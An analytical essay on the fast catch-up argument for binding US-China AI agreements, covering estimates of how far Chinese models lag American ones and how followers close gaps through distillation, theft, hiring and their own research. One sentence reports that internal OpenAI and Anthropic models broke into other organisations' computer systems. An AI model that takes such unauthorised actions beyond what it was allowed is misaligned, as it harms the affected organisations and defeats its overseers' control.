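# Fast catch-up as an argument for international AI agreements over unilateral restraint

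## The argument and the terms it uses

The fast catch-up argument is a case for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Rivals copy or match the leading AI systems within months, so some people concerned with AI safety conclude that a pause or strict regulation by one country cannot work alone, and that the United States and China, or a wider group of states, need a binding agreement. They chiefly fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can stop them. Many also worry about people using the systems for cyberattacks or to build weapons. Officials who oppose any slowdown start from the same fact about rivals but argue for the opposite policy.

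### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. The leader is the country or company that has them, and a follower is one that is trying to catch up. In most of the debate, the leader is the United States and the follower is China, but the terms also apply to companies within the same country. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

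The lag is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model from June matches an American one from January of the same year, the lag is five months, or more if the American company had its model running privately before then. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. Own research is the progress the follower would make with no help from the leader's work. Diffusion is the progress it makes by using what the leader has already found, through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Catch-up time can be longer than the lag because, once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to borrow as it gets closer.

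In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, expresses this as an equation. The follower's speed is the sum of its own research and a diffusion term, which is a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap, about 11 per cent a month in the paper's example. Gan takes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Given the model's other assumptions, those two figures imply that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. All three figures apply to the scenario, and nobody has measured them for China.

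Unilateral restraint is a pause, slowdown or strict regulation of frontier AI that one country adopts whatever others do. In a mutual pause, two or more countries halt capability research (the work that makes models stronger) under an agreement. Safety research continues in Gan's version, and pause proposals generally let people keep using existing models. Pacing, a looser term, means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping to an agreement.

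### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Followers close gaps in months.
2. The danger does not depend on who builds the system.
3. Restraint by one country therefore delays the danger by little and costs that country its lead.
4. Only a rule that binds followers too can buy more time.

A country that wants more time should therefore seek such a rule.

The US government broadly accepts the empirical claim that followers close gaps in months. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported in *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*.

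Whether the danger depends on who builds the system is partly a question of fact and partly one of values. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) writes that a superintelligence that escapes human control will be humanity's problem, not just an American or Chinese one. If nobody knows how to control such a system, the nationality of its engineers makes no difference. But developers may differ in how much care they take. Gan's scenario, for instance, assumes that a month of safety research in the follower country adds half as much knowledge as a month in the leader country, though a Chinese official might well assume the reverse. The value judgement concerns systems that do stay under control. People have to weigh how bad it would be for a rival government to own one against the chance of a system that no government controls. A person who finds the two outcomes about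 equally bad will accept a good deal of risk to stay ahead.

The claim that a country pausing alone would gain little time and lose its lead involves several questions. How long the leader could pause before a follower caught up is an empirical question. Whether that time counts as "little" depends on what researchers could do with it, and how much losing the lead matters is a question of values. One objection to the claim is that a follower that relies largely on copying would itself slow down if the leader stopped producing things to copy, so a unilateral pause might slow the whole world somewhat. Opponents of an early pause reply that the gap would still shrink, and that a leader that uses up its lead now has less room to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous.

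The word "only" is the weak point in the last premise. A leader might also gain time by making catch-up harder through chip controls and better security, then use some of the longer lead for safety work. A rule that formally binds followers gains no time unless they comply with it.

All four premises rest on a judgement that the argument's supporters often leave unstated, which is that more time is worth the delay. Delay postpones whatever good the technology would do, and a person who thinks the danger is small has no reason to accept that. President Donald Trump is one such person. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him calling the companies' warnings "a hoax" and insisting that robots will not take over the world. Evidence about lags cannot persuade him, because he does not think the danger is large enough to justify delay.

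### One premise, opposite conclusions

On 8 September 2026 Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the remark and calls for talks between the two governments. Supporters of an agreement also think that an American pause would fail if China carried on, and they see this as the reason the two countries need a deal.

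The two sides disagree about what China is willing to do, which evidence about lags cannot settle because it shows only what a follower is able to do. Bessent's statement is about China's willingness, which may depend on what it is offered. The Center for American Progress notes that because Bessent refused a pause on the grounds that China would not cooperate, Chinese cooperation might change the American position, but it also might not.

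Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. If nobody can change the rules, racing is the sensible choice and Bessent is right. Supporters of an agreement want to change the rules by adding checks that expose cheating soon enough for the other side to respond. Gan analyzes such a game and finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breach costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Racing by both sides is also a stable outcome of the same game, so the model alone is no reason to expect a deal.

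Trump's objection goes further than Bessent's. Garekar quotes the president as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and adding that the United States is ahead and should stay there. For someone who believes that, even a perfectly verified mutual pause has a drawback, since it halts a race that America expects to win. Bessent has since left some room for talks. In November the Treasury Secretary described a new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence" and a direct channel for incident alerts, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but neither would slow anyone down.

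Much of the public debate about pausing AI overlooks what supporters propose. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a bilateral agreement and the other keeps attacking a unilateral pause. Alexander's supporter insists that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and cites the movement's leading voices. The activist group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop, so that no country is disadvantaged by agreeing. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of protests, wants company leaders to first promise to pause if others do, then the United States and China to make the same promise, and then the rest of the world to join. Alexander's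 supporter grants that there are serious objections, among them that China might refuse, or might sign and then cheat.

"Almost nobody" is a fair description of what these advocates ultimately want, but a less fair one of all the measures they back. PauseAI has also written on its website that individual countries can and should pause right now. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and halt the most advanced American AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders also wants the government to work to prevent superintelligence abroad, but in Cappelletti's account the domestic halt ends when American rules are ready, whatever China does. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled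 Congress, but it is the clearest recent example of the policy that the fast catch-up argument is directed against.

### Where the argument comes from

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by launch, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a study of Chinese reactions, reports that some Chinese professionals also signed. The most common reply to the letter was "What about China?"

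The Future of Life Institute answered within two days. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. The first point is the premise that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. The second amounts to a denial of fast catch-up, which the institute needed because its pause would have applied to the very few developers who could train such models at the time. In the same document, the institute conceded that the rules it hoped for would take longer than six months to agree. So even if both points were right, the answer addressed only the early part of the problem.

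In January 2025 it became much harder to assume that followers would need a long time to catch up. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. R1 reasons through a problem step by step before answering. On tests of mathematics and programming it came close to o1, a model of the same type that OpenAI had first shown in September 2024, about four months earlier. R1 was evidence that others could catch up during a six-month pause, though it didn't prove that a Chinese company could lead, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

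Later appeals dropped the fixed term and looked for ways to bind everyone. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered over 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, called for a mechanism for companies and governments to slow or pause AI development together. A month later both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

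*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, so society may need "the option to buy time". But the statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

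The signers ask for the ability to slow down, but they don't call for a slowdown now, say how one would work, or mention China. The list of signers still drew attention because it included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The stored text of the statement has 1,171 signatures, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 by early August. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

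The signatures are strong evidence that people inside the companies feel unable to stop alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment published beside the statement, writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatures are much weaker evidence of how fast China would overtake a paused America, since few of the signers study that question. The companies also have interests of their own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. When Amodei made a similar appeal in September, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called it an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an established firm uses rules to hold back newer rivals. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, but the signers doubt that one company's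 restraint would achieve enough.

### What a judge of the argument must settle

The questions below come in the order in which the answers depend on one another.

1. How far behind are the followers, counting models that the leader has not released?
2. How do they close the gap, and how much of their progress would survive if the leader stopped producing work to copy?
3. How long could a country pause alone before a follower overtook it?
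4. What would restraint by one country achieve in that time, and would it raise or lower the danger for the world as a whole?
5. What would an agreement have to limit in order to do better?
6. Could each party check that the others were complying, when the know-how spreads so easily?
7. For how long could an agreement survive the temptation to advance in secret?
8. Would the United States and China accept one?
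9. Would a wide lead, kept through chip controls, security and speed, reduce the danger more than an agreement would?

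## How far behind the followers are

Recent estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about two to eight months. Much of the disagreement arises because evaluators use different tests, apply different rules for when a follower has caught up, and measure on different dates. SPAR (2026), a research project, compared three measures of the gap and found that the largest was nearly five times the smallest.

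### Lag on a combined index

Most estimates of the lag start from an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. The evaluator takes the follower's best score, finds the last day when the leader's best score was no higher, and counts the days since then.

The research group Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index to compare Chinese and American models, and found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April.

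Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models came from China, and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. The same data also support estimates of six months and about seven. To get four, Epoch's analysts recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. A model can meet that standard even if it is probably the weaker of the two. When the analysts required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The seven-month estimate comes from the average gap of 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

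Estimates of the lag based on a single model are noisy. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag five months. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148 to 159. At the bottom of that range it would be weaker than GPT-5, from August 2025, and at the top it would be about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

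A more recent calculation gives a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had come out.

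The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next big release, then drops, so release-day figures show the lag at its smallest. Suppose a company releases a flagship every three months and is two months behind at each release. It will be five months behind just before the next one, and three and a half months behind on average. Headlines about a new model usually don't account for this, but Epoch's averages do because they cover every day in the period.

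### What a leaderboard gap means

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index compares American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, which the AI Index reports as a 2.7 per cent difference. That percentage means very little, even though it sounds like near parity.

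Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores has meaning because the zero is arbitrary. If Arena took 1,000 points off every model's score, the two scores would be 503 and 464, and the same gap would be 8.4 per cent. If it added 1,000 points, the gap would be 1.6 per cent. Neither change would affect the votes or any prediction about which model wins.

The 39-point difference does have a meaning. On the usual scale, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison is

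P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in points. With d = 39, P is about 0.56. Leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the American model's answer in 56 comparisons out of 100 and the Chinese model's in the other 44.

Neither 2.7 per cent nor 56 per cent gives a lag in months. Calculating one requires knowing when the best American model had 1,464 points, or how fast the top score was rising. A 39-point gap would be a three-month lag if the leaders gained 13 points a month, and nearly eight months if they gained 5. That lag would apply only to people's preferences between models' answers, which is what Arena measures. Voters can quickly judge tone and clarity, but they may miss a subtle error, and a single vote is weak evidence of whether a model could run a project for a day without help.

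### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

The eight-month estimate relies on item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The analysts find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.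 V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

An average can hide a lot, and here the gap varied enormously between tests:

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
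|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrites software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solves abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
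| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solves school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

One explanation for the pattern is that developers tune their models to well-known public tests, so the models do worse on questions they could not have prepared for. The results on PortBench and the puzzle set fit this. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and gives tuning as a plausible reason. But the hacking challenges are public, and V4 Pro did badly on those too. The difficulty of a test also matters, because when every model scores above 90 per cent, as on the mathematics test, the leader cannot score much higher than the rest.

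Chinese companies do not seem to exaggerate their scores more than American ones do. SPAR compared 194 scores published by developers with independent results. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. The comparison covers only inflated scores on the same test, so it cannot rule out that one group prepares harder for public tests in general.

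CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so some readers will wonder whether it has an interest in making Chinese models look weak. But it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. The statistics are a more serious concern. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard method assumes. CAISI had only 35 models to compare, while an exam board may have thousands of pupils. The method also gives each model a single ability score and weights five subject areas equally. A model that is nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking lags by a different amount in each, so changing the weights would change the overall estimate.

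The next Chinese model that the agency assessed in full was not as far behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed overall like GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between two newer versions of Opus, but on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5.

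### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. In a preliminary evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of working autonomously as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of very roughly half a year.

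This would be a good measure for judging the fast catch-up argument, because people most fear systems that can work for a long time without supervision. But the comparison is now more than a year old. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to skip some models. In a forum post, louismegatron pointed out that METR's newer, larger set of tasks had no results for any Chinese model.

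The same post argues from the older data that Chinese models can match American ones if they get a second try. A model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt succeeds at least once in n independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so two attempts at 30 per cent give 51 per cent. Chinese models are cheap enough to run twice. But somebody has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for code with automatic tests and hard for most research. Attempts are also not independent if the model lacks a skill the task requires, since it will then fail every time.

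Newer evidence comes from hacking tests. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, then Moonshot's latest model. In the first, K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average.

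These results do not convert neatly into a lag in months, and they cover only one skill, tested on a network without defenders. Still, they suggest that followers are weaker at long tasks than their scores on short questions imply. This could happen because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 32 steps without a mistake in 72 per cent of attempts, while a model that is right 97 per cent of the time does so in only 38 per cent.

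### Models the tests leave out

Published lags leave out most unreleased models, which is the other reason that Epoch AI gives for thinking its estimate too low.

A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues from one case that the true gap was about six months. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The release dates alone suggest a lag of about two months at most, but Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it.

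The four extra months are one person's estimate for an unusual model, and the right correction varies by skill. In CAISI's tests, a preview version of Mythos scored 57 per cent at turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, it led GPT-5.5 by only about two points. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would make the real lag shorter.

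Many people use "open-weight" and "Chinese" interchangeably. Epoch AI notes that nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed, so the open-weight lag and China's lag have been similar. But the two can differ. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December 2026, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro was also available as a paid service from 23 October, 12 days before Moonshot released its weights. Counted from that day, China's lag was 52 days rather than 64. If Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even if China fell no further behind.

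### Narrowing or widening

The gap narrowed considerably between spring 2024, when Chinese models were only just passing GPT-4, and January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind. Since then the gap has fluctuated without a clear trend. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025, and by slightly more in early 2026.

Kimi K3 seemed to change that in July 2026. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could cut the gap to weeks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, on 12. But *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that a preliminary, unofficial estimate on Epoch's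 index puts K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that is right, K3 was a normal step forward and the excitement came mostly from its benchmark results. Raschka's figure for K3, 95 days, is also much longer than the weeks that analysts suggested.

The gap can change quickly, as it did in the autumn. The commentator She Zongming (佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*) observed that from late July until K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which put speed and low cost ahead of maximum ability, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagships. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, one of those cheaper models, scored below K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but it is a poor guide to the best model DeepSeek could build.

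Just before K3.1 Pro arrived, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Progress Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro then scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the gap was back to 11 or 12 points by 4 December. A new American flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, now led the index. Anyone who looked only in late October would have thought that China had nearly caught up.

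*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with comparisons over longer periods. Each benchmark suits models from a particular era, because old tests become too easy to separate new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index partly for this reason, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in the spring and K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, although K3.1 Pro is much stronger.

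The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier advances 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would equal about 16 points.

### A range to use

China's released models were probably three to eight months behind at the end of 2026. The lower figure is K3.1 Pro's lag on the Progress Index in early December, and the upper figure is CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five or six months is a reasonable single estimate, since the upper figure dates from April and GLM-5.2 had already done better by June.

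Unreleased American models probably add another month or two to the lag, and may sometimes add more, as in the Mythos case. Adding one month to the lower figure and two to the upper one puts the lag behind the true frontier at four to ten months, with seven as a middle value. This range is a judgement, because nobody outside the companies can compare their private models. Bessent's three to six months better fits the lag behind released models, while the six-month lag in Gan's scenario is plausible whether or not unreleased models are counted.

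Which part of the range applies depends on the danger. For short questions in mathematics and science, the lag may be close to zero. Most fears of losing control of AI involve long, independent work, such as hacking a network or automating AI research. For that work, the upper half of the range is the safer assumption.

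## How followers catch up

If the leader stopped, a follower's progress would depend less on how fast it had been catching up than on how it had been doing so. A follower's own research would continue through an American pause, but the diffusion of American advances would fade.

Two followers could both be six months behind the leader and advancing as fast as it is, yet fare differently if the leader paused. A follower that doesn't use the leader's work would catch up in six months and then move ahead. One that only copies the leader would close the gap more and more slowly and never get ahead. Just before the pause, nobody could distinguish the two by their benchmark scores.

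Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three options for a company short of compute. It can improve its algorithms and data faster than its rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on the output of their models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them.

Diffusion would continue after a pause began, because a follower could keep querying existing models and studying published work until it had little left to learn from them.

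### Published research and open weights

When a leading developer sells a model, rivals can learn a lot about it by talking to it and by reading the papers and technical documents that come with it, according to the AI Futures Project. They also learn that an approach works, which saves them from spending months on ones that don't.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough and the others work out the key advances and reproduce them. By their measurements, the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. That figure covers every means of catching up, so it does not isolate what followers learn from published work.

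Open weights transfer more than a paper does, because the recipient gets a working model. Since most of the best open models are Chinese, much of the benefit goes to American companies or other Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that Z.ai had adopted a technique from DeepSeek that makes models cheaper to run. An American idea that reaches one Chinese company can therefore soon reach the rest.

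### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains another model on the replies. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. They also warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

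*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model's output to train another model. The stronger model can write new training material, show its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data, or grade the other model's answers. Grading matters most for complicated work, because a simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite.

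OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation campaigns on their services. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that in the most detailed report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. If the three companies split the tokens from the exchanges equally, each got roughly 8 to 21 times that number.

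The comparison probably overstates the benefit. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that developers often spend many tokens refining existing data into a few good examples. On the other hand, the figures cover only campaigns that the companies caught and disclosed.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They call it the "critical core" of the companies' development work and say it greatly shortens the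 time and reduces the money needed to train a frontier model.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. This is good evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile, but a cheap method can be worthwhile without supplying most of the progress. Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies' list of American models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but the agencies don't distinguish these from V3 and R1. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3.

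A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

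The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the official's view with an argument from timing. Its paper *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed by a few months since early 2025, which fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than independent innovation. But a company that copied published methods would also trail by a few months, as would one that did all its own research at the leader's pace after a late start.

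Some people who build models are sceptical for technical reasons. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly gets a model started, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils, and says that companies prefer distillation largely because paying human experts to write examples is slow and expensive. If so, Chinese companies could replace much of what they now take from American models, though more slowly and at greater expense. CNAS's point about grading partly answers this, because an American model can help with the reinforcement learning too.

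The benefit of distillation also varies between companies and skills. Lambert's newsletter describes large gains where a company has not yet built its own training process for a skill. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of data of their own. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

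Distillation probably helps Chinese companies, though unevenly, and the public evidence does not establish that it is the main reason they keep up. Resolving that question would not be enough to judge the fast catch-up argument, because the "algorithms" and "model design" that the two people mentioned to Reuters may also come partly from American papers and products. Diffusion as a whole could therefore contribute a lot even if distillation contributes little.

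### Theft and hiring

Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, but stealing the weights would give a thief the whole model, even if the leader had never released it. The thief's country would have that model's capabilities immediately but would still have to build the next model. Stolen methods take longer to put to use, but engineers can apply them to several generations of models.

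How much theft helps followers catch up is unknown, because a successful thief has no reason to disclose it and the victim may not notice. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals both weights and methods but stays three to six months behind through 2028, mainly because it has less compute. The scenario is a forecast based on the group's assumptions, so it is little evidence of how much theft has already happened.

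Companies also learn from each other by hiring a competitor's best researchers at higher salaries and asking them about its technical secrets. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason that the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* notes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States, the current leader, for pay and compute. Some may later take what they have learned back to China, but this transfer of know-how is hard to measure. An American pause might increase the flow to China, since researchers who wanted to keep working at the frontier would have a reason to leave.

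### American chips

Smuggled chips give the follower more compute for copying and for its own research. Using them is not diffusion in the sense used here, because the chips contain none of the leader's AI research. An American pause on research would not by itself cut off the supply.

Chinese companies get restricted American chips by smuggling or renting them, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on the company's Chinese competitors. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because US export law covered chip sales but not remote access.

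These cases show that the supply is substantial, but not how large it is in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

### Own research

Chinese companies also make their own advances, many of which help them do more with scarce compute, as Chan told the House committee. They have relied heavily on mixture-of-experts models, a design they did not invent. These models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so a large model takes less compute to run. DeepSeek and Moonshot have developed more efficient ways for a model to keep track of long texts, and Moonshot has released a model that saves memory by storing its parameters as very short numbers.

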